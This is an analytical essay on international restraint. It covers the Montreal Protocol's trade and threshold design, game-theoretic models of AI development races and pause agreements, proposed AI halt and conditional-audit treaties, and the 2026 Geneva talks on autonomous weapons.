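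The treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. Parties that ratified early therefore did not have to follow the limits while most of the market remained outside the treaty. Within a year of its entry into force, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. They also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, for a later import ban. A non-member could be exempted from the bans if the members found that it fully complied with the limits.

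The threshold and the trade ban reinforced each other. Suppose that joining costs a country 4 units, and that losing access to the whole world market would cost it 10. If members make up a share *s* of that market, staying out costs 10*s*, so the country does better to join when

10*s* ≥ 4,

or when *s* is at least 0.4. If a treaty could start with a fifth of the market, staying out would cost only 2 and the country would not join. With two-thirds of the market inside, staying out costs about 6.7. Each new member then raises the cost for the remaining outsiders.

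Poorer countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year could delay each step by ten years. India, which planned to expand its use of CFCs, still resisted joining at first, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund for rich countries to pay poorer countries' extra costs of compliance. In the example, a payment of 4 would cover the full cost of joining.

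The treaty also provided that the 50 per cent cut would apply unless two-thirds of the voting parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Members could adopt deeper cuts in chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, if the majority represented at least half of consumption. These decisions bound every member. A single member could block such a change only if it accounted for more than half of consumption. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

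### Barrett's self-enforcing treaty

The economist Scott Barrett uses the Montreal Protocol as his main example of a self-enforcing agreement, one that countries join and obey out of self-interest, without a world government to make them. Trade bans usually hurt the countries that impose them, so non-members may not believe the threat of one. Barrett (1999) argues that the protocol's threat was credible because members had good reason to carry it out. A ban would stop production from moving to non-members, a shift known as leakage that normally makes cooperation harder.

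The threat of trade restrictions also discouraged cheating. At worst, a member that breaks the rules behaves as if it had never joined, so a penalty large enough to keep it in the treaty is also large enough to make it comply. When Russia threatened not to comply in the 1990s, the other parties implicitly threatened to restrict trade with it, and Barrett judges that this worked. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), he adds that the fund made this threat more legitimate, because poorer countries could join without ending up worse off.

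These terms may have mattered less for the United States, which accounted for almost half of world CFC use in the mid-1970s. In 1987 the EPA estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive or born by 2075. It valued this benefit at about $1.3 trillion, while industry put the cost of a freeze at about $1 billion. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) draws on Barrett's work to argue that the United States would have gained by making the cuts alone. It contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which the United States rejected after prominent analyses suggested its costs to the country would far exceed the benefits.

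Supporting the ozone treaty required little restraint from the American government, but the treaty required more from some other countries. The economic study *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* estimated that CFC production would have tripled over fifty years without the treaty, and that developing countries bore the greatest costs of preventing this.

### How long the restraint lasted

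DuPont continued to support phasing out CFCs, and in 1991 its executives urged the EPA to speed up the process. President George H. W. Bush later moved the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. But DuPont testified against an early ban on its new products, HCFCs, arguing that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in them. Its support for limits followed its commercial interests fairly closely, although in 1991 it accepted limits on the most damaging HCFCs.

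The United States also showed less restraint when substitutes were harder to find. Rich countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, by 2005, except for critical uses that treaty members exempted. The United States obtained the largest exemptions, and it consumed more than twice as much methyl bromide in 2004 as in 2002.

CFCs were easier to give up for several reasons. Fewer than six major companies dominated production, so there were few to persuade. Those companies were also the best placed to develop and sell substitutes. Refrigerator makers could accept a much higher price for the coolant because it was a small part of the machine's cost.

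Governments could also measure what they had agreed to limit. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone, and requires annual reports. Scientists can check the reported totals against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply without any trade sanctions.

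## What models of an AI race predict

Emissions of CFC-11 rose for about six years before scientists reported the increase, and the members of the ozone treaty still had time to respond. The participants in an AI race may have much less time. If one of them is about to win, a threat to retaliate next year would not deter anyone.

### Restraint over many rounds

The one-shot inequality applied to a single proposed rule. Suppose two rivals have accepted a shared limit and decide in every round, perhaps every six months, whether to keep it. A rival that breaks the limit gains *g* at once. The other side then abandons the limit too, so the breaker loses *v*, the value of mutual restraint, in every later round.

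Let β be the weight that each rival puts on the next round compared with the present one. The round after that counts for β², and so on, so the later losses are worth *v*β/(1 − β) today. Restraint holds when they are at least as large as *g*, which works out as

β ≥ *g*/(*g* + *v*).

The weight is β = δ(1 − *h*), where δ is patience and *h* is the chance in each round that the race ends and leaves no future cooperation to lose.

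With *g* = 6 and *v* = 4, restraint holds only if β is at least 0.6. If δ = 0.9, raising *h* from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers β from 0.81 to 0.54, and restraint fails once *h* passes one-third. The rivals are as patient as before and the temptation is no larger, but they now think the end is near. A clean record in the early years of an agreement is therefore poor evidence that the rivals will comply in the late ones.

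Slow detection similarly makes restraint harder to sustain. If the other side takes *T* rounds to notice a breach, the side that broke the agreement gains *g* in each of those rounds, and the condition for restraint becomes β^*T* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *v*). At β = 0.81, restraint survives a delay of two rounds (0.81² ≈ 0.66) but not three (0.81³ ≈ 0.53).

Even when the condition holds, restraint is only one possible outcome. If each side expects the other to break the limit, both will. Restraint also depends on retaliation hurting the side that breaks the limit. If that side has pulled far enough ahead, it may no longer care what its rival does, so *v* shrinks as *g* grows.

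### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that much of the later work draws on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

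A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each of *N* teams then chooses

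*s* = μ/(*eN*),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Additional rivals and greater enmity both lower the safety level. A higher μ raises it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ to match it, and its expected payoff from winning would then also be *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to cut its safety and compete. At *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 per cent of the time.

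The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about rivals raises the risk because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while a team without that information cannot tell when cutting safety would help. Reducing enmity lowers the risk. With five fully informed teams, halving enmity (*e*) lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 45 per cent.

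The results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. When μ and enmity are low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

The finding about information complicates treaty design, because inspectors learn about the states they inspect. The model contains no treaty, so it doesn't show that inspections are harmful, but it does give a reason to design inspections that confirm compliance while revealing as little as possible about who is ahead.

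### When pausing is in a state's interest

The 2013 model assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its bitterest rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption to test the claim that each state's interests must conflict with a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance across almost the whole economy. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

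The players are two states, one of which may have a lead. Each chooses once whether to race or to pause. A racing state develops AI at a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A pausing state keeps developing AI, but more slowly and at a safety level of 1. If both pause, one of them still wins, and does so safely.

A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). A catastrophe costs both states *C*, whichever of them caused it, and *C* can be greater than 1. When both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

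*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is again the lead and σ is technological uncertainty. At σ = 0.1, a lead of 0.2 gives the leader an 88 per cent chance. If one state races while the other pauses, the racer's odds of winning are multiplied by exp(*B*), where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. With *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, its odds become about 4.5 times as good.

Roussel and colleagues derive the value of *C* at which each state would rather pause. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state does best to pause against a pausing rival if

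*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × [1 − exp(−*B*)] × *q* − 1,

and against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × [exp(*B*) − 1] × *q* − 1.

Both thresholds rise with *q*, because a state that expects to lose anyway gives up less by gambling. Mutual pausing is an equilibrium when *C* is above the first threshold for both states.

Take *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *C* = 3, so that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The equations then give these expected payoffs:

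| Choices | No lead: leader / laggard | Lead of 0.2: leader / laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.88 / 0.12 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | −0.19 / 0.33 | 0.45 / 0.15 |
| Leader races, laggard pauses | 0.33 / −0.19 | 0.39 / −0.41 |
| Both race | −0.03 / −0.03 | 0.30 / −0.35 |

When neither state has a lead, each does best by matching the other. Pausing has a higher payoff than racing if the rival pauses (0.50 against 0.33), and racing has a higher payoff if the rival races (−0.03 against −0.19). Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust because the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other.

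With a lead of 0.2, the leader now does better by pausing whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard does better by racing, since pausing too would leave it only a 12 per cent chance of winning. In this situation, called Subversion, the laggard wins 38 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of catastrophe is about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race.

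However, the effect of a lead isn't steady. At *C* = 3, the laggard is no longer willing to pause once the lead passes about 0.12, but the leader isn't willing to pause alone until the lead reaches about 0.14, so both states race between those values.

Roussel and colleagues call the remaining two situations Preemption and Safe Harmony. With no lead, Preemption occurs when *C* is below 1.59, and both states race. Safe Harmony occurs when *C* is above 8.86, and each state pauses whatever the other does. With a lead of 0.2, a *C* of 3.56 is enough to make the laggard pause too, because it knows that the leader will.

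A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, the lower threshold at parity drops from 1.59 to 0.81. Greater uncertainty also makes pausing easier. At σ = 0.2, the thresholds at parity are 0.76 and 2.16, so two equal states that estimate *C* at 3 would both pause without needing to trust each other.

In Roussel and colleagues' equations, σ measures how far luck outweighs a lead or a burst of speed. They interpret it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so somebody always succeeds. The model would need another outcome to represent a serious chance that nobody does.

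### How much a first defector gains

A state that has joined an agreement may still ask what it would gain by breaking it first. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on secure AI chips, measure an agreement's stability by how likely the first defector is to win the race that follows. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. Winning the race is worth *w*, and both losing it and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. If *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the first defector's chance of winning if it does not, the agreement is stable when

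*w*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1.

With *w* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, which Aarne and Petrie consider reasonable, *p* has to stay below 0.74, so a defector would need roughly three-to-one odds of winning to gain from defecting. The limit is sensitive to *w* and falls to 0.56 if states value victory at twice the status quo.

When *d* exceeds 1 − 1/*w*, or one-third in this example, even certain victory would not justify defecting. Aarne and Petrie admit that this scenario is unrealistic, because a defector sure of winning could slow down and make its own work safer. (They print the cut-off as 1/*w*, which does not follow from their inequality.)

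Agreements score better on this measure if a cheat gains little before others respond. Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that rely on AI chips with a tamper-resistant second processor. Under a verification agreement, the processor reports what the chip has been doing, and states respond to violations themselves. Under a ruleset agreement, the chip blocks forbidden computations, such as training a very large model that has not passed safety checks.

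Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset agreement, which builds the limits into hardware. If inspectors detect a breach under a verification agreement, the other side can drop its own restraint the same day. Under a ruleset agreement, a state might secretly find a way around the limits while its rivals' chips still obeyed them. Suppose the first defector wins 55 per cent of the time under verification and 80 per cent under a broken ruleset. With *w* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, defecting is worth 0.74 under verification and 1.08 under the ruleset, so only the ruleset agreement collapses.

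Verification alone works less well if a very short breach could be decisive. With near-real-time monitoring, the breach would have to succeed within hours, which Aarne and Petrie thought implausible in 2025. If a breach could succeed that quickly, hardware limits would work better, provided they held, because they would prevent the state from starting the forbidden work.

A verification agreement can also collapse suddenly. Its members keep large stocks of unrestricted chips and could use all of them for forbidden methods as soon as the agreement failed, which would make the resulting race more dangerous. A higher *d* in the inequality makes defection less attractive, so such an agreement could be both more stable and more disastrous if it failed.

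The hardware design also affects who can block a rule. Updates to a ruleset would need signatures from all or most of the participating states. A state that had found a flaw could refuse to sign the fix and remain the only one free of the limits. But if the chips' software expired unless the states renewed it, a refusal could stop AI work everywhere. Russia had similar leverage over the Syrian aid mandate. Aarne and Petrie suggest that giving states this power over AI might even be desirable, since development would then need the consent of every major state.

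### Two opposite effects of a lead

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a lead makes the leader more willing to pause. Aarne and Petrie reach the opposite result. In their model, a state with an 88 per cent chance of winning would refuse to cooperate because it would get 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.88 = 1.19 from racing and only 1 from cooperating. For it to join, the risk of catastrophe would have to rise from 10 to about 24 per cent, or the laggard would have to offer concessions that made cooperation more valuable to the leader.

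Restraint means something different in each model. In the first, a leader that pauses keeps its lead and probably still wins, but more safely. In the second, cooperation preserves the existing balance of power, so the leader gives up a likely victory. A rule that requires everyone to test AI systems more carefully is closer to the first model, while a rule that makes everyone stop is closer to the second. A dominant actor's lead may therefore make it more willing to accept safety standards but less willing to accept a halt.

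### A halt and a conditional treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a halt led by the United States and China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which AI development continues until auditors find an unacceptable risk. Both papers use the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model as a rough guide to its capability.

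| | Halt | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| When development stops | Soon after adoption | When auditors find an unacceptable risk |
| What stops | Training above 10²⁴ operations and research towards superintelligence | Development of the model concerned |
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | AI safety institutes |
| Main checks | Declared chip sites, inspectors and intelligence agencies | Model audits, reports from cloud companies and inspections |
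| Enforcement | Measures ranging from sanctions to military action | Governments pause development in their own countries |

The halt would prohibit training runs slightly smaller than those behind good models of mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site within 120 days.

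Because the two leading states' council acts by consensus, neither state could loosen the ban alone, but either could block a surprise inspection on its own territory. To compensate, the draft would give both countries all of the coalition's monitoring data and let each run its own intelligence effort. A member with credible evidence of a violation could also act alone, using cyberattacks or strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. Between the two superpowers, the treaty would depend on the threat of retaliation, much as cooperation does in the repeated game.

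The halt would also have to cover research. Better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year, according to an estimate that the proposal cites. At that rate, a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²⁴ two years later. Small groups can do such research on ordinary computers, so it is much harder to monitor than a data centre.

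The conditional treaty would require less at first. Government-backed AI safety institutes would choose the computing threshold and examine models above it during development. Unless the institutes were convinced that a model did not pose an unacceptable risk of misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, the governments would have to ensure that its development paused. Scholefield and colleagues want the treaty to cover both military and civilian models and say that it needs both the United States and China. The treaty differs from a conditional commitment, in which one actor accepts a limit if its rivals do, because its condition is an audit result.

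Much depends on how good the audits are and whether other countries believe them. In 2024 the UK's institute said that tests could not certify a system as safe. Security rules may allow only a country's own institute to examine its most sensitive models in depth. An American institute would then decide whether an American company had to stop, and China would have to trust its judgement. The United States would have to trust China's institute in the same way. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could reduce suspicion between countries.

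A halt would require sacrifices from the first day, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that a halt would cede the American lead and that neither superpower was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept one. A dominant actor that expects to win therefore has a strong reason to block a halt. Such an actor could more easily let the conditional treaty pass, because the treaty leaves a lead intact until an audit goes badly.

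But a bad audit is most likely when models are already very capable and each side may think the race is nearly over. In the repeated game, that is when *h* has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 and restraint fails. A halt is meant to keep *h* low by stopping everyone well before the end. It would not remove the temptation to cheat, because a state could restart quickly with existing chips. The proposal discusses destroying the chips and their supply chain, which might add a decade to any attempt to break out, but recommends monitoring them instead to preserve their safe uses.

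### Where the assumptions matter

All the two-player models treat a state as one decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues justify using only two players by noting that few countries have the necessary chips and talent. They expect pausing to be rational less often with more players, as in the 2013 model. A third country also matters in the repeated game, because it can end the race for the other two. In the earlier example, the two leaders could not sustain restraint if outsiders alone had a 40 per cent chance of finishing in each round, however well the leaders monitored each other. The proposed halt therefore includes export controls and pressure on states outside it. By the proposal's estimate, a deal between the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

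Treating each state as a single player is harder to defend. Private companies do much of the AI development, and a company may value winning more than its government does. Roussel and colleagues accept that governments also play "nested games", such as an American president's contest for re-election within four years. A policy that serves the country over twenty years may be bad for the people who have to adopt it. They leave these games to future work, so their result describes what states would do if they acted consistently in their own long-term interest.

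The models also assume that both sides see the same danger. If they disagree, one sceptical government can be enough to start a race. Suppose one of two equally placed states puts *C* at 3 and the other puts it at 1. The second is below the threshold of 1.59, so it races whatever the first does. The first would pause if its rival did, but it needs a *C* of 8.86 to pause against a racing rival, so it races too.

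Roussel and colleagues concede that they treat *C* as an objective quantity and that different beliefs could change the result. They argue that concern is rising everywhere, citing open letters, opinion polls, the AI safety summits and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The polls cover American opinion, so they are weak evidence of how the Chinese leadership would estimate *C*. The 15 per cent risk from racing also comes from surveys of AI researchers, not from governments. If racing carried a risk of only 5 per cent, with a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, the threshold for mutual pausing at parity would rise from 1.59 to 2.93.

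The assumption of a decisive winner has less predictable effects. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, making the loser better off favours restraint because there is less to gain by winning. In Aarne and Petrie's model, it makes an agreement less stable because a state that defects and loses is better off than before, while the value of keeping the agreement is unchanged. Aarne and Petrie treat losing the race as equal to a catastrophe, though they acknowledge that a state would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.4 instead of 0, and keeping the agreement were still worth 1, the agreement would be stable only if the defector's chance of winning were below 0.65, compared with 0.74 before.

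In Roussel and colleagues' model, the race ends when one state builds superintelligence, but they note that the loser might carry on and build its own. The winner's caution would then not protect anyone from the loser's haste, so a leader could no longer make the outcome safe just by pausing and winning.

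## The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

A state that gives up autonomous weapons may still have to fight an enemy that keeps them, just as a country that pauses AI development may still be harmed by a rival that rushes ahead. States have sought a common limit mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose review conference in November 2026 agreed on wording weaker than "negotiate". States add protocols on particular weapons to the convention. Magnus Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the newest of its five protocols, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. Løvold's reports give an unusually detailed account of the talks, but he isn't a neutral observer, since he works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

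### How the consensus rule works

Under the convention's consensus rule, a state that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent, or it can put a reservation on record first. Turkey recorded a reservation before the review conference, when it told a group of experts that it would join the consensus on their report, but on a "clear understanding" about part of the text, according to a United Nations transcript.

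Unlike many international bodies, this convention can't settle a deadlock by majority vote, even when the dispute is only about the agenda, as Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks*. He cites Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus began as an aspiration and became a condition for doing anything.

### What the experts agreed

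In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether it would be legally binding. The Dutch chair circulated a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties among them.

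The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending it. RBC-Ukraine reports that the delegates removed a requirement that a person check any AI-identified target before a strike. Neither country then objected, so the record shows unanimous agreement, although their power to object had already changed the text, as with a hidden veto in the Security Council.

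### The proposals before the conference

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Diplomats would meet for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft to that year's annual meeting, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

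The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions leading to voluntary guidelines. The United States also wanted more time, proposing that any negotiations last five years, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, although RBC-Ukraine describes the five years as time to agree on the mandate itself.

Even the seven-state mandate would only have started talks, without requiring any state to give up a weapon. The resulting protocol would have needed another consensus decision before any state could join it. An opponent still had good reason to object early. Krick observed that a state loses more goodwill by vetoing a text once everyone else has settled on it, so refusing to negotiate in 2026 probably lost an opponent less goodwill than rejecting a finished protocol in 2028 would have.

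### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia's obstruction began before the conference. On 12 and 13 November it refused to approve the agendas of two smaller meetings under the convention unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted assurance that the observers' session would stop if any state complained of a breach. Its main target was the European Union, which attends as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland, Germany, Panama, Britain and the United States all criticised the conditions, and both meetings ended without an agenda.

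Russia raised the same objection when the review conference opened on 16 November, again blocking the agenda and forcing delegates into informal talks behind closed doors. Its representative told the conference, "You can count on the full, positive and constructive support of the Russian Federation," according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. On Thursday Russia demanded changes to passages of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons. Delegates were still negotiating on the last night.

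The mandate became weaker in stages, which Løvold (2026) traces in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| When | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol", "instrument" or "instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
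| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

Supporters of a treaty made most of Friday night's concessions to win over Russia and the United States. At 2:00 a.m. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both were gone from the text. The conference adopted the resulting text shortly before 5:00, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

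The instrument is to cover how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with "other possible measures". The experts' recommendation on its legal status is due in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a legally binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports. She also regretted that the procedural dispute had prevented the conference from reviewing how states implement existing rules.

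### Who blocked the treaty mandate

Press accounts differ on who blocked binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) attributes the block to "major military powers" and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Mother Jones lists the same three. Løvold's headline blames Russia and the United States, but in his account of the final hours only Russia refuses to accept the word "negotiate".

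Diplomats who were in the room mostly support the narrower version. One told Agence France-Presse on the last night that a single delegation was still actively opposing negotiations, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. Diplomats also told The Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept. All of them spoke anonymously, and the two outlets may have quoted some of the same people. Head Topics' *128 Nations Back Two-Year Process for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Treaty in Geneva* says only that "some countries" disliked the word, so Russia may not have been the only one to object to it.

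It seems most likely that Russia blocked the mandate to negotiate after the United States had helped to weaken it. The diplomat who described a near-consensus on the last night was referring to a draft that mostly restated existing law. We can't tell whether Washington would have objected to a stronger draft if Russia had given way. Israel opposed binding rules, but none of these reports describes a specific Israeli objection at the talks.

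The positions of Britain, France and Germany are harder to establish. Antena 3's summary of the Guardian report lists all three among the opponents of a new binding law, alongside Japan, South Korea and Turkey. But it also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. Both statements could be true if these governments would accept a protocol that restated existing law but not one that added prohibitions.

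France fits this explanation. It tried to build support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, and one of Friday night's drafts used nearly the same formula. There is less evidence about Germany and Britain. Both resisted Russia's conditions on observers, but a government can defend the EU's right to speak without wanting a treaty. What they would have accepted remains disputed.

The Guardian also lists China among the states that supported a protocol or were ready to accept one. Three weeks earlier, however, China had abstained on a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at a French foreign policy institute, describes its position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

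### Obstruction, bargaining and costless support

Russia obstructed the conference for most of the week. It withheld consent on matters unrelated to the mandate, which used up time needed for the mandate itself. Campaigners suggested that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. But Russia was also quarrelling with the EU over the war, so it might have blocked the agenda even without a treaty proposal.

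Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Other delegates suspected that this was a tactic. Whether or not the claim was true, it helped Russia, because any concessions would have to come from the other delegations.

The United States negotiated for weaker text and then let it pass, in September and again in November. American objections to Russia's conditions on observers suggest that Washington wanted the conference to produce something. Russia also let the mandate pass once the wording it disliked was removed. By then neither country had much reason to block it. The mandate required no change in their weapons programmes, and the consensus rule lets either of them stop a binding protocol later. Blocking would have brought blame and strengthened the case for negotiating a treaty in another forum.

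Letting the final text pass therefore showed little restraint. Whether they keep cooperating will be clearer in 2028, but the previous review conference, in 2021, is not encouraging. It also sent the subject back to experts after Russia, the United States and others resisted, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Then, too, the American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text.

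A state can also support a rule because it knows that another state will stop it. Suppose a treaty would cost a state 4 units, speaking in favour earns it 1 in goodwill, and blocking the treaty itself would cost it 1. If *q* is the chance that somebody else blocks, support is worth

1 − 4(1 − *q*)

on average, while blocking is worth −1. Support is the better choice whenever *q* is above 0.5. At *q* = 0.9 it is worth 0.6, so the state gains by praising a treaty it does not want. If the other state drops its objection, *q* falls to 0 and support is worth −3. The quiet opponent then has to object openly.

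Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, hinted at something like this when he told journalists that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. This is an accusation from a supporter of the treaty, and as reported, he did not name the countries.

China and Iran are the most obvious states to suspect of relying on Russia to block a protocol, but the evidence does not prove that either did. Both abstained in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and both were reportedly open to a protocol in Geneva, where Russia was likely to object. But the two proposals had different wording, and the governments may have changed their minds. Each would also have had a veto over the protocol's contents, so agreeing to negotiate would have risked little even without Russia.

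### The General Assembly's votes

The First Committee of the General Assembly, which handles disarmament, includes every UN member and decides by majority. On 29 October 2026 it adopted a resolution urging the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

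The 163 states that voted for the resolution are not all ready to negotiate a ban without the military powers. The resolution asked for an instrument within the convention, and that instrument need not be binding. Løvold says 130 countries have signalled support for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a lower count partway through the conference. Even fewer states support more specific commitments.

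| Position | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Voted for negotiations on an instrument | 163 |
| Have signalled support for a treaty | 130 |
| Backed a binding instrument during the conference | 98 |
| Ready to negotiate from the experts' text | More than 70 |
| Supported a one-year deadline for a protocol | About 12 |

Campaign groups compiled several of these figures, and the figures cover different sets of states. At least 35 of the countries that voted for the resolution are not parties to the convention. Still, the table suggests that a treaty conference outside the convention would begin with far fewer committed participants than the vote implies.

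### Leaving the forum

Supporters of a treaty can avoid Russia's veto by negotiating somewhere else, as states did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other states to prepare a similar "parallel process". Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots has also suggested the General Assembly. A majority there could start negotiations but could not make any state join the resulting treaty.

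Participants in such a process could write stronger rules because they would not need Russian or American consent. Austria argued for this in 2025, warning the experts that adopting a poor definition merely to reach consensus could damage the discussions for decades. The United States replied that states needed both quality and consensus and could achieve them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The 2026 result supports Austria's position.

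The drawback is that the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties. Stern nevertheless judged that reaching agreement among willing states and then pressing the rest had largely worked for landmines. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A powerful country that stays out can make states that did join less willing to restrain themselves, especially its neighbours.

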